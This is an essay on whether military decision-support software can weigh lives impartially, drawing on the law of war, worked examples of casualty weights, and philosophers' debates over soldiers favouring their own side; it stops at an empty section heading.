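# Impartiality and collective welfare in automated military decision support

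## What do military decision-support systems do, and whose lives do they weigh?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends or ranks options for a human who decides. Armed forces use it to find targets in drone footage, match weapons to targets, compare plans of attack and estimate how many civilians a strike will kill. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, groups these tools with navigation apps and the recommendation engines of online shops, which also reduce a mass of data to a few options. Militaries have used simple versions for decades, for instance to pick out aircraft for air defence crews. Newer ones, such as the US armed forces' Maven Smart System, rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules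 that a programmer wrote.

The options in a military decision-support system differ in who suffers. A plan that spares the attacker's soldiers may kill more people in the town under attack, so whoever builds the software settles, knowingly or not, how much each of those deaths counts. One possible approach is impartiality, which means giving no one's interests within a stated group extra weight because of who they are. Partiality means giving some people's interests extra weight because of their tie to the decision-maker, as when a commander puts his own troops first. A designer who wanted an impartial system would probably have it rank options by collective welfare, meaning how well a group fares as a whole, judged from how each member fares. Whether an army could field such a system depends on what impartiality requires of people at war, whether anyone can encode it in a decision rule,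 and whether the rule would still work against an enemy who knows about it.

### Advice and autonomy

A military decision-support system produces a map, a score or a plan that a person has to act on, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort decision-support systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, and note that one system can do all three. A map of known enemy positions is descriptive, a forecast that a convoy will take the northern road is predictive, and a recommendation to hit the convoy with long-range artillery is prescriptive. The recommendation already contains a weighing of harms, which someone using only the map would still have to do.

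In practice, decision-support systems are less distinct from autonomous weapons than their definitions suggest. The same recognition and planning tools could run inside a weapon that fires by itself. And when one program merges several steps that staff officers used to take separately, the human may have nothing left to do except approve or reject the result. Holland Michel maintains in the ICRC study that a decision remains a human act even when the person does exactly what the software proposed. Nadibaidze and her co-authors are more worried that a human in the loop may contribute very little judgement. Matthias Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems* (2024), argues that advisory software could have a bigger impact than autonomous weapons because it can shape decisions about where to send both machines and soldiers. These positions are compatible, since a commander can remain responsible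 even if the people who designed the software gain much of the influence over who lives and dies.

### The legal rules

Three rules of the law of war govern what a commander may do with a recommendation to attack. States wrote them into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which came into force in 1978. According to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), 169 states had joined it by April 2010. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the main duties also bind states as customary law.

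Article 48 sets out the rule of *distinction*. Parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

*Proportionality* is the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Article 51(5)(b), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, covers civilian death, injury and damage to civilian objects, alone or in combination. The test depends on what the attacker expected, so a software estimate made before the strike has legal importance. The treaty sets no exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage for software to apply, and no number above which harm becomes excessive.

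Article 57 requires *precautions in attack*. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires them to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. *Principle of precautions*, from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), adds that the required care rises with the risk to civilians. Article 58 separately obliges each party to protect the civilians under its own control against the effects of attacks, as the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains.

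According to an ICRC report on an expert meeting, incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the remaining harm to be excessive. For example, an attack expected to kill four civilians may be proportionate to the destruction of a rocket launcher but still unlawful if a different weapon could feasibly have destroyed it with only one expected death.

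The proportionality rule is impartial in that it gives no less weight to civilians of the enemy's nationality, but its scope is narrow. The deaths of enemy fighters do not count as incidental harm, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to a wounded fighter lying beside the target does, because the wording does not cover that case. The rule does not mention the attacker's own soldiers either, and whether their safety is part of the "military advantage" belongs to a larger dispute about how far soldiers may favour their own side. In its foreword to Holland Michel's study, the ICRC insists that humans must make these legal judgements themselves, though they may consult a computed estimate.

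### From sensor data to approval

Suppose rockets are hitting an army's garrison, and the army wants to destroy the launcher, which is somewhere in a nearby town.

The search begins with software that combines drone video, radar returns and intercepted calls. A recognition program then gives each object a confidence score, which measures how closely it matches earlier examples. Someone has to choose the score at which an object becomes a candidate target. Raising that score keeps more civilian trucks off the list, but it may also leave off a launcher that goes on killing soldiers. Whoever chooses it is already weighing harm to civilians against harm to soldiers, though an engineer may treat the choice as a matter of accuracy. Mistakes at this stage can be fatal. The ICRC study cites an air strike in Gaza in December 2008, which decision makers approved after mistaking oxygen tanks carried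 by civilians for rockets. It also cites Skynet, an American program that scored people in Pakistan from their phone records and gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to al-Qaeda than many actual members.

There are usually more potential targets than aircraft to attack them, so staff rank the targets. They may score each one for military significance, or use network analysis, in which a man who receives far more calls than his associates looks like a leader. The ranking determines who is protected from attack first. If the score reflects only threats to troops, a launcher aimed at a garrison will rank above an identical launcher aimed at a village.

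The staff then choose a weapon. Software predicts each weapon's effects from its blast radius, the construction of the building and the number of people nearby, and estimates the probability that it will destroy the target. A large bomb is more likely to destroy the target but endangers more people nearby. If a smaller one misses, the launcher may fire on the garrison again before a second attempt. Holland Michel points out that a planning tool can do harm at this stage even if it plays no part in the final decision to attack, for example by leading the staff to use a high-fragmentation weapon close to civilians.

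Another program estimates the civilian harm a strike would cause. Users enter the weapon, how the aircraft will deliver it, the type of target and any civilians or civilian buildings nearby, and the program returns a score. In many modern militaries, a higher commander makes the decision if the score is above a threshold. Some armies have preset a limit on expected civilian deaths, above which a strike needs higher approval or is refused. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model, and older tools could not always account for people and vehicles passing by at the moment of the strike.

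The commander can also choose an alternative to the air strike, such as a raid on foot or waiting until the street is empty. Software can list how long each plan would take, what resources it would use and how many people would probably die. The comparison between groups is clearest here, because the air strike places most of the risk on residents, the raid shifts much of it to the attacker's soldiers, and waiting leaves it with the garrison. Planners call reducing the risk to their own soldiers "force protection".

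Klaus objects to automating this calculation at all. He argues that soldiers accept that a human commander will weigh their lives against an objective, but that an algorithm that computes attrition rates reduces them, the enemy's troops and civilians to data points and hides the moral significance of the choice. He concedes that basic computer tools already help estimate civilian harm, but he worries about how much further such an algorithm would distance the decision maker from the people affected. His objection has force against a system that shows a commander one recommended plan and no alternatives, but less against one that lists expected deaths by group, because a commander who decides by instinct also trades lives against each other and leaves no figures for anyone to check.

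The commander then approves, changes or rejects the strike. Monitoring continues until impact because the attacker may have to suspend the attack if civilians walk into the area. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the weapon destroyed the launcher and who else it hit.

The same problem arises when casualties outnumber medics, who must then decide whom to treat first. Software can rank patients by the urgency of their injuries and their chance of survival. The legal standard is much stricter here than in planning an attack. Article 10 of Protocol I covers the wounded of all parties and permits no distinction among them except on medical grounds. An army must therefore give a wounded enemy soldier the same priority as its own soldier with the same wound, even if it was trying to kill him an hour earlier.

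### Where the weights come from

A life weight is how much a decision rule counts one person's death relative to another's. The simplest kind is an explicit number that somebody typed into a formula. Holland Michel notes that optimisation depends on numbers for abstract qualities such as the military significance of a target or the vulnerability of an asset. A designer could treat lives the same way and subtract a fixed penalty for each expected death.

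A system that leaves that number out still weighs civilian deaths implicitly, through whatever it is built to maximise. In the launcher example, suppose destroying the launcher is worth 10 points. A large bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, with 4 expected civilian deaths, while a small bomb has a 70 per cent chance, with 1 expected death. A program that maximises expected points will recommend the large bomb, by 9 points to 7. This calculation gives civilian deaths a weight of zero.

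If each expected civilian death subtracts *w* points, the large bomb scores 9 − 4*w* and the small one 7 − *w*, so the large bomb scores higher only while *w* is below two thirds of a point. If nothing else separates the two options, a commander who has these figures and picks the large bomb is acting as though a civilian death counted for less than a fifteenth as much as the launcher, even if he never considered that ratio. A casualty limit works differently. Expected deaths have no effect up to the limit, and a total above it stops the strike or sends it to a higher commander. Under a limit of five, both bombs pass, and the limit by itself gives no reason to prefer the smaller one.

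Real measures of success can leave people out in the same way. The ICRC study mentions one that counts the serious or lethal wounds that warhead fragments inflict on standing personnel. Another, for conventional battles, combines the share of enemy vehicles destroyed with the share of the attacker's own forces lost, but leaves out civilian deaths. Some simulations go further and assume that whatever is bad for one side is good for the other. If a programmer applies that assumption to casualties without separating fighters from civilians, the simulation counts every death on the enemy's side as a gain, so even civilian lives there have negative weight. Holland Michel objects that some outcomes are bad for both sides.

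Other weights arise by accident from missing or uneven data. Civilians who don't appear in any sensor data or database add nothing to an estimate of civilian harm, however heavily the formula penalises each death. If a search tool holds more threat reports about one district, perhaps only because analysts looked there more often, it will make that district's residents seem more dangerous than their neighbours. Klaus refers to reports from drone warfare in which biased labelling and interpretation contributed to attacks on people largely because of their apparent tribal affiliation. In a machine-learning system, such a weight may be spread across millions of parameters without any programmer having put it there, and reading the code would not reveal it.

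The omission can also be simple. Before the 2015 American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, operators failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system. According to the US military's investigation, which the ICRC study cites, that failure contributed to the crew mistaking the hospital for a Taliban compound.

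## What does impartiality require?

A triage program can rank the wounded purely by urgency and still do nothing for an enemy soldier whom nobody has entered into it. In *Impartiality*, Bernard Gert (2005) calls a person impartial in respect R with regard to group G if and only if the person's actions in respect R are not influenced at all by which members of G gain or suffer from them. By this definition, the program can be impartial with regard to the patients entered into it without being impartial with regard to all the wounded. An order to "be impartial" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a respect and a group.

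### Respect and group

Suppose a medic has five wounded soldiers to treat, three from her own unit and two from the enemy's. She treats her own three first, in order of need, ignoring rank and friendship. She is impartial with regard to her unit in the order of treatment, but not with regard to all five, because an enemy with a severed artery has to wait while she splints a comrade's finger. If she treats all five in order of need, she is impartial with regard to all the wounded, which is the group that Article 10 of Protocol I prescribes. She may still spend her break at a friend's bedside, because she only has to be impartial in treatment.

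Gert rejects the common idea that impartiality means treating like cases alike. He imagines a disgruntled baseball umpire who changes the width of the strike zone every three innings without caring which team it helps. That umpire is inconsistent and bad at his job, yet impartial between the teams. By the same reasoning, a triage program that makes random mistakes is inaccurate but not partial. Anyone who calls it partial has to show that its mistakes depend on who the patients are. A program can also be impartial between some groups and partial between others. One that puts younger patients first may favour neither army, much as an umpire who likes high-scoring games can favour batters over pitchers without favouring either team.

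The definition leaves open which group to choose. Gert thinks no impartial method could settle that, because a method can only be impartial with regard to a group already chosen. The economist Amartya Sen offers a partial remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), he distinguishes closed impartiality, which operates within a fixed group, from open impartiality, which also gives outsiders' viewpoints adequate attention. He objects that closed impartiality does little to overcome prejudices the whole group shares. For example, a planning staff could be fair to each of its own battalions without ever hearing from anyone who lives in the town.

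Gert wanted the group to include at least all moral agents, but he thought morality requires impartiality only about breaking moral rules, such as those against killing and causing pain. It doesn't require impartiality about helping, because no one can relieve pain impartially for everybody. This limit suits private charity better than an army hospital, which has few enough patients to put in one queue. Gert is much stricter about killing. He holds that a person may break a moral rule only if he would be willing for everyone to know that they too may break it in the same circumstances. A commander who accepts four civilian deaths to destroy a rocket launcher would have to accept that the enemy may kill four civilians on his side to destroy a similar one. Gert still expects impartial people to disagree, since they can rank death, pain and disability differently.

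### Anonymity and the swap test

Theorists of collective welfare express impartiality as a condition called anonymity. They write an outcome for *n* people as a list (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ), where *u*ᵢ is the welfare of person *i*. A ranking of outcomes is anonymous if rearranging the numbers among the people always produces an equally ranked outcome. For two people, (8, 3) and (3, 8) must rank equally.

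The swap test follows from this. A tester exchanges the nationality, side or name of the people in a case and checks whether the verdict changes. Suppose planners are comparing two plans that are otherwise equal: an air strike expected to kill three residents and a raid expected to kill two of the planners' own soldiers. The tester exchanges the two groups, so that the strike would kill three soldiers and the raid two residents. Each new outcome rearranges the old one, so under anonymity the two are equally good. The swap must therefore leave the ranking of the plans unchanged.

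A rule might count a soldier's death *w* times as much as a resident's and recommend the plan with the lower weighted total. In the original case, the totals are 3 for the strike and 2*w* for the raid, so the rule recommends the strike if *w* is above 1.5. After the exchange, the totals are 3*w* for the strike and 2 for the raid, so it recommends the raid if *w* is above two thirds. With *w* at 2, the recommendation changes and the rule fails, but with *w* at 1.2, the rule recommends the raid both times and passes even though it is partial. A closer case would catch this rule, because with 100 deaths under one plan and 99 under the other, the recommendation changes for any *w* above about 1.01. Seeing no change in a few lopsided cases therefore rules out only large differences in weight.

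A rule can also count as impartial because it ignores everyone. In the launcher example, the program that chose the larger bomb gave civilian deaths a weight of zero, and would have done so whatever the civilians' nationality. A designer who wants a rule to give weight to people's welfare, as well as treat them equally, needs a further condition, such as that one outcome is better than another if somebody fares better in it and nobody fares worse.

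The idea behind the test is older than the formal condition. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (1907) held that it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are two different individuals. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must give a reasonable ground for treating them differently. Sidgwick thought this self-evident but admitted that it gives incomplete guidance. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way he would complain of himself. A failed swap test likewise puts the burden on the designer. The designer may have a good answer, perhaps that changing a patient's nationality also changed which hospital could take him. The tester can then hold that fact fixed and try again.

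Whether a rule passes a test of changing places depends on who is exchanged. A rule under which each army counts its own soldiers double fails if the tester exchanges only the people at risk, but passes if the tester exchanges the commanders too, because each side then favours its own just as the other did. Sidgwick's principle doesn't settle which exchange is right, since a defender of the rule can say that being *my* soldier is a relevant circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a worse case of the same gap, in which a racist who sincerely believes that one race's welfare matters less, and that everyone ought to agree, can satisfy a minimal demand for universal judgements. Anonymity is more demanding because it excludes both rules by definition, so someone who accepts either rule will want an argument for anonymity itself.

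### Unequal treatment and unequal causes

Impartiality requires giving everyone's interests equal consideration, then letting differences in need or desert decide how each person is treated. An impartial medic may therefore spend more time with one patient than another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a court that sends every defendant to prison for a year, guilty or innocent. The court treats the defendants equally but ignores what each of them deserves.

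William Godwin argued in 1793 that a rescuer at a burning building should save Archbishop Fénelon before a chambermaid, even if she were the rescuer's mother, because Fénelon's writings would benefit thousands. Godwin counted everyone affected, including the readers, and gave no one extra weight. An army could use the same reasoning to treat a wounded surgeon first because she will save others. Article 10 rules this out for the wounded, since a patient's usefulness is not a medical ground. Judging patients by their usefulness can also easily reintroduce partiality. If a program scores patients by their contribution to one side's war effort, its scores will change when the tester swaps which side each patient belongs to.

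Impartiality between persons doesn't require neutrality between causes. A judge who gives both parties the same hearing may still find one of them in the wrong, and software that gives equal weight to lives on both sides could still recommend defeating an invader. One of the oldest surviving arguments for impartial concern came from people who took sides.

### Mozi, Smith and Sidgwick

Mozi was a Chinese thinker of the fifth century BC whose school rivalled the Confucians. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* translates his doctrine of *jian'ai* as impartial concern, which makes no distinction between self and other or between associates and strangers. His followers formed a paramilitary community and advised small states on how to resist sieges.

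Mozi's case against aggressive war (*Book 5*, Chinese Text Project, translated by W. P. Mei) begins with a man who steals peaches from an orchard. Stealing pigs is worse, stealing horses is worse than that, and murder is worse still, because others suffer more in each case. Ten murders are ten times as wrong as one. Yet gentlemen who condemn these acts applaud an attack on a whole state, like someone who calls a little black "black" and a lot of it "white". Mozi's opponents pointed out that four or five states had grown rich by conquest. He replied that a drug which helps four or five patients in ten thousand is not a good medicine. This is an argument from collective welfare, because Mozi also counts the states that lost.

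They also reminded Mozi that the sage-kings he admired had fought wars. He answered that those campaigns were "punishment", not "attack", and cited portents as evidence that Heaven had ordered them, including a rain of blood and dragons in a temple. No modern military staff could use that criterion, and almost any army would describe its own war as punishment. Still, someone who cares equally about everyone can reject the portents, keep the distinction, and use it to hold that one side should lose.

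Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), approached impartiality through the psychology of judgement. The landscape outside his window seems far smaller than the room where he writes, and he corrects the error by imagining himself about equally far from both. Smith argued that a person comparing his own interests with a stranger's needs to make the same correction, by viewing both through the eyes of a third person with no particular connection to either. His example is a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man would sleep soundly that night, though he would lie awake if he were to lose his little finger the next day. But he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million lives to save the finger. Smith concluded that reason and conscience restrain people here, because their sympathy for strangers is too weak to do it.

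Smith's impartial spectator considers more than the sum of gains and losses. He forbids a poor man to steal from a rich one even when the thief would gain much more than the victim would lose. He also disapproves of a father who feels no more for his own son than for another man's. Smith doubted that the spectator would have much influence in war. The only impartial observers are neutral nations far away, and each citizen wants the approval of fellow citizens who share his hostility to the enemy. If Smith was right, officers who review a recommendation only among themselves lack the impartial observer they most need.

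Sidgwick gave a more abstract argument. He wrote that no individual's good matters more than anyone else's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to result in one case than in the other. He added that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, so far as he can attain it, and not merely at some part of it. He concluded that each person must give anyone else's good as much weight as his own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

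The American philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts the first step and questions the second. People can see that, from an impartial standpoint, their concerns matter no more than a stranger's, and still wonder whether having their own lives to live gives them reasons of a different kind. Sidgwick's exception for knowledge also needs care in military use. Planners usually know far more about where their own troops are than about who is inside a building. This difference justifies weighting a possible death by its probability, but not leaving it out because nobody can confirm it.

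### Claims that resist adding up

Mozi and Sidgwick would both let a large enough benefit to many people justify a loss to one. Suppose officials frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. Even if they counted his interests in the total, he can still complain that they did not treat him impartially. Immanuel Kant and his successors take that complaint seriously because they hold that each person has an equal dignity, which forbids others to treat anyone merely as a means. Cottingham's *Impartiality* (1998) traces this tradition's demand for impartiality to fairness and equal respect, and notes that the tradition tends to leave open how much partiality people may show.

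Contractualists ask what rules people could agree on. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He thought they would secure equal liberties and allow only those inequalities that benefit the worst off. John Harsanyi used a similar device to argue for utilitarianism, so the veil alone does not determine which principles people would choose. T. M. Scanlon, who does not use a veil, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of general rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. On Scanlon's view, planners who choose the air strike would need a rule permitting it that the residents it endangers could not reasonably reject. A rule would not automatically meet that test because it led to fewer deaths in total.

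Suppose a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five others. John Taurek proposed tossing a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of rescue, and saw this as the way to show them equal respect. Most people would save the five, but Taurek objected that this gives the one no chance.

Taurek denied that separate people's goods add up to an overall good, but one argument for saving the five does not require adding them. Call the lone swimmer Ana, and let Ben be one of the five. Anonymity implies that an outcome in which only Ana survives is exactly as good as one in which only Ben survives. An outcome in which all five survive is better than one in which only Ben does, because four people fare better and nobody fares worse. So it is also better than the outcome in which only Ana survives. To defend flipping a coin, Taurek has to reject one of these steps or deny that outcomes can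 be better or worse overall, and the second seems closer to his view.

I find the cost of that denial high for anyone building a system that has to rank outcomes.

However, the argument shows only which outcome is better. A Kantian can accept it in cases of rescue and still deny that planners may kill a bystander to bring about the better outcome.

### Integrity and personal ties

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that strict impartiality misdescribes what it is to have a life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that some commitments, which he called ground projects, are part of who a person is. Someone who gives them up because a calculation requires it may have no reason left to be moral, or even to go on living. In Williams's best-known example, a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams said the man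 has "one thought too many" if he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations.

One reply is that Williams was describing private life. The political theorist Brian Barry observed that common sense already expects strict impartiality of judges and bureaucrats in their official capacities, and complained that consequentialists demand it in all conduct. An officer who approves a strike acts in an official capacity, and the software that advises him has no ground projects to lose. This weakens Williams's objection but does not remove it, because the officer has to live with what he does on the software's advice.

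A broader objection starts from relationships. Parents owe their own children special care, and most people would think it monstrous to regard one's child as just one among millions. Philosophers disagree about why. Some point to the value of personal projects and others to the value of the relationship itself. Simon Keller argues that the reasons lie in the individual one cares about, and that the relationship only enables those reasons to count. Cottingham describes an Aristotelian defence, in which partiality is part of virtues, such as friendship, that people need to develop their human potential.

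Impartialists can accept much of this, because a permission for everyone to favour their own children is itself impartial. The permission also has limits. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not kill a stranger's child to get the food. Gert likewise rejects partiality towards friends in breaking moral rules. It is harder to say which relationships justify favouritism. Friendship seems to justify some and shared ethnicity does not, but it is disputed whether comrades and fellow nationals are more like friends or more like people who share an ethnicity.

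R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that impartial reasoning can justify partiality in daily life. He separated two levels of moral thought. At the critical level, a thinker, ideally an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, chooses general principles by giving everyone's interests equal weight. At the intuitive level, ordinary people, who are short of time and prone to favour themselves, follow those principles without recalculating. An archangel might well choose the principle that parents should look after their own children, because parents know what their children need and more children would do well under it. Sidgwick had already argued that each person, even with a view to universal good, should chiefly look after a limited number of people close to him. On this account, Williams's husband needs only the thought that she is his wife when he acts, and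 can leave the impartial justification for calmer reflection.

Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, doubted that one person can keep the two levels apart. He argued that Sidgwick's impartial standpoint separates the justification of conduct from the dispositions that make up someone's moral identity. A husband who regards his love as a means of increasing general welfare may not be able to go on loving in the same way. If different people occupy the two levels, the result is what Williams called esoteric morality, in which a reflective few know the real justification and everyone else follows the rules. Military software could easily produce that arrangement, with designers who understand the weights and officers who see only a recommendation. Showing officers the weights would address the objection to secrecy, but not Williams's doubt that one person can keep the two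 levels apart.

Hare's defence of partial rules also depends on facts that can change. Suppose each army's medics treat their own casualties first because those are the only ones they can locate. Once software gives them a map of all the wounded, that reason disappears, and the rule needs a different justification.

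## May soldiers favour their own side?

A commander needs a much stronger justification than a medic for favouring his comrades. A medic who treats her comrades first makes strangers wait, but a commander may protect his by shelling a building with strangers inside.

Suppose an army has to take a foreign town where enemy fighters live among civilians. Plan A is to shell the fighters' positions from a distance, and planners expect it to cost the lives of one of their own soldiers and six civilians. Plan B is to send soldiers from house to house, at an expected cost of three soldiers and one civilian. Either plan would take the town. If a decision rule counts a soldier's death *k* times as much as a civilian's, plan A has a weighted total of *k* + 6 and plan B has 3*k* + 1. The rule recommends plan A when

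*k* + 6 < 3*k* + 1,

which holds only if *k* is above 2.5. With equal weights the rule recommends plan B, because it costs four lives and plan A costs seven. It still recommends plan B if it counts soldiers double, by 7 to 8. A commander can therefore favour his own troops quite heavily before it changes this particular decision.

### The citizen in uniform

In 2005, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher who advised his army's college of national defence, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli major general, published a doctrine for fighting terrorism. It ranks the people a state should protect. The state's own civilians come first, and foreign civilians under its "effective control", such as the residents of occupied territory, come second. Its own soldiers come third, ahead of uninvolved foreign civilians outside its control.

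Kasher writes in Israel National News' *A View of International Law* that armies usually rank the duty to minimise casualties among combatants last. He and Yadlin reject that order. They see a soldier as a citizen in uniform, and in Israel he is often a conscript. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) imagine him asking what justifies the risk his state is exposing him to. They think the defence of his fellow citizens is a good answer, but that nobody has given him a compelling justification for the additional risk of separating terrorists from their neighbours in a place his state does not control.

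If the ranking is strict, *k* has no upper limit in a town outside the state's control, and the army should choose plan A even if it would kill sixty civilians. In a town under the state's control, the army should choose plan B, because the civilians there outrank the soldiers. But the doctrine also requires proportionality and an effort to minimise harm to civilians, and Kasher and Yadlin call it absurd to attribute a "zero risk" policy to them. They expect soldiers to take whatever risks the mission itself requires, and they count the soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage when they judge proportionality. If they judged six civilian deaths proportionate, they would probably choose plan A, which implies a *k* above 2.5 in this case. They would refuse to name a *k*, since they sort risks only into justified and excessive ones.

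They reasonably object to the rival standard, under which soldiers should accept "some risk" to protect civilians. Each commander would interpret that phrase differently, while a large operation needs one rule for everybody. A programmer would have the same trouble interpreting it, but "excessive risk" is no easier to program.

Kasher and Yadlin also deny that soldiers are always safer than the civilians around them. Fighters aim at soldiers, who also face mines and tunnels dug for attacks and kidnappings. Civilians can often take cover or leave after a warning. Planners can settle this dispute about expected deaths separately from the dispute about *k*. If most residents have fled and plan A would kill two civilians instead of six, plan A is better for any *k* above 0.5, and an army that weighs all lives equally would choose it.

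### The same care for all civilians

The doctrine became notorious after Israel's campaign in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09. In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010) reports that the campaign killed more than a thousand Palestinians, most of them civilians according to most observers, and that ten Israeli soldiers died, four of them from friendly fire. Many Israelis believed that Kasher and Yadlin had influenced how the army fought.

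That spring the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit and the American political theorist Michael Walzer published a reply. They wrote that armies should fight among the other side's civilians with the same care as among their own citizens (quoted in Rocker 2009, *Bombing civilians*). They supported this rule with a series of hypothetical cases. In the first, Hezbollah captures an Israeli kibbutz, and the army has to retake it with Israeli citizens inside. In the second, the hostages are American Jews who support Israel, and in another they are Americans who came to protest against it. In the last, the residents have escaped, and Hezbollah has brought in villagers from southern Lebanon as human shields. Margalit and Walzer found no case in which soldiers could take less care.

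In a June 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin called the kibbutz a straw man because it lies in Israel, so their guidelines require the army to protect everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army in effective control of a place would have no need to attack it. Their reply seems stronger to me, because the doctrine, as Kasher and Yadlin defend it, makes a hostage's protection depend on a border that does not affect the danger she is in.

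The two sides also disagreed about what soldiers have to give up. Walzer had argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must try to prevent civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them, and must make sacrifices to do so. Kasher and Yadlin said they agreed, but that a sacrifice need not involve danger, and they cited the more than 150,000 warning calls Israel made to people in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer answered that American forces in Vietnam had also warned civilians to leave "free fire zones", and that some stayed because they were old or ill, or had nowhere to go. They argued that an army has to find out who has stayed, which usually means putting soldiers at risk.

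The Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri found the comparison preposterous. He wrote that no elected leader could promise to endanger soldiers for enemy civilians as he would for the people they went to war to defend. Margalit and Walzer then narrowed their claim. They now held that a state must protect its own civilians against attacks from anyone, but must protect foreign civilians only when it is the one attacking. It may send soldiers on a dangerous rescue for its own citizens without owing the same to foreigners. This concession answers much of Avineri's objection, but it doesn't change the case of the town, because the attacking army creates the danger there.

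Margalit and Walzer give no value for *k*. They require only that it stay the same when the tester replaces the six foreign civilians with six of the army's own citizens. If the army would go from house to house to spare its own citizens, it has to do so for the foreigners too. This is only a partial swap test because it never swaps civilians with soldiers. Margalit and Walzer would object to a full swap because they think soldiers should bear more of the danger than civilians. They would choose plan B unless the danger to the soldiers was close to suicidal or made the mission impossibly difficult.

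### Luban's exchange rate

In *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, the American legal philosopher David Luban (2011) comes closest to making this calculation. Fighting from a distance instead of at close quarters puts civilians at more risk and soldiers at less. Luban divides the increase in risk to civilians by the reduction in risk to soldiers, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio. Plan A kills five more civilians than plan B and saves two soldiers, so its ratio is 5/2, the same 2.5 as before. For any pair of plans like these, a rule prefers the plan that is safer for soldiers only if *k* exceeds the ratio.

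Luban borrows an example from Walzer. Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He shouted a warning first so that civilians could come out, although Germans might have come out shooting. Luban supposes that the warning gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of injury if there are Germans below, and that silence means certain injury for any civilians. The ratio of the civilians' risk to his is then 2 to 1. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, however, the warning gives Richards a 5 per cent chance of injury, so he would overestimate his danger tenfold if he considered only what would happen if Germans were there. Luban puts the ratio in this case at 20 to 1. (It is 18 to 1 if the civilians' risk is also multiplied by the nine-in-ten chance that they are the ones in the cellar.)

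For Luban, equal worth means that soldiers must never choose a tactic with a ratio above one, so he rejects plan A. He thinks they must also accept some ratios below one, perhaps well below, because soldiers, like firefighters, belong to a profession that includes taking risks for others, and because their own violence causes the danger. Suppose a third plan would save one more civilian than plan B at the cost of two more soldiers. A rule with *k* at 1 rejects it, while Luban's soldiers might have to accept it. A programmer could imitate him by setting *k* at 0.4, but that would misstate his view, since he does not think a soldier's life is worth less than half a civilian's. Luban also says a fifty per cent chance of death or injury may be too much to ask of Richards, however many civilians it would spare, and no ratio can express that limit.

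Some officers would defend a higher *k* by calling soldiers "assets", whose survival helps to win the war. Luban replies that this counts the soldier twice, as a person and as a means to victory, while counting the civilian only once. The soldier may go on to save lives, but so may the civilian, who could be a surgeon or the mother of eight children. Luban concludes that nobody should speculate about such future effects. That seems too strong when the effect is near and planners can estimate it. If losing three engineers would leave a minefield next to a village uncleared, planners should include the expected deaths in the village in the comparison, but this gives them no reason to multiply the value of every soldier.

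### Limited partiality

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka takes a middle position. In a 2005 passage that Luban quotes, Hurka says that citizens are less close to one another than parents and children are, so their ties justify less partiality. But he thinks that, on a common-sense view, people should still show some partiality towards fellow citizens, and governments must. This suggests a *k* somewhat above one, at least if we set aside that soldiers are armed and civilians are not. He does not say in the passage whether *k* could be as high as 2.5, so a designer who wanted to follow him would have to choose the value themselves.

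Luban answers that, by common sense, people may favour their own side in some matters but not in others. An American may feel more obliged to rebuild New Orleans than Port-au-Prince. But he would not want a foreign bank robber to get a longer sentence than an American one, and he would not drive less carefully around foreign pedestrians when abroad. Luban thinks the town resembles the driving case. Soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy's violence, but everyone has the same duty not to inflict violence on the innocent.

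Seth Lazar, a philosopher who defends special duties to one's associates, objects that wars always harm innocent people, so no army could defend its country if the duty not to harm them always came first. Luban replies that the army in his example can still fight at close quarters. His reply works for the town, where plan B would succeed, but not if plan A were the only way to stop an attack on the army's own cities. In that case, Lazar's argument that a duty to protect can outweigh a duty not to harm has much more force.

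### Responsibility for the threat

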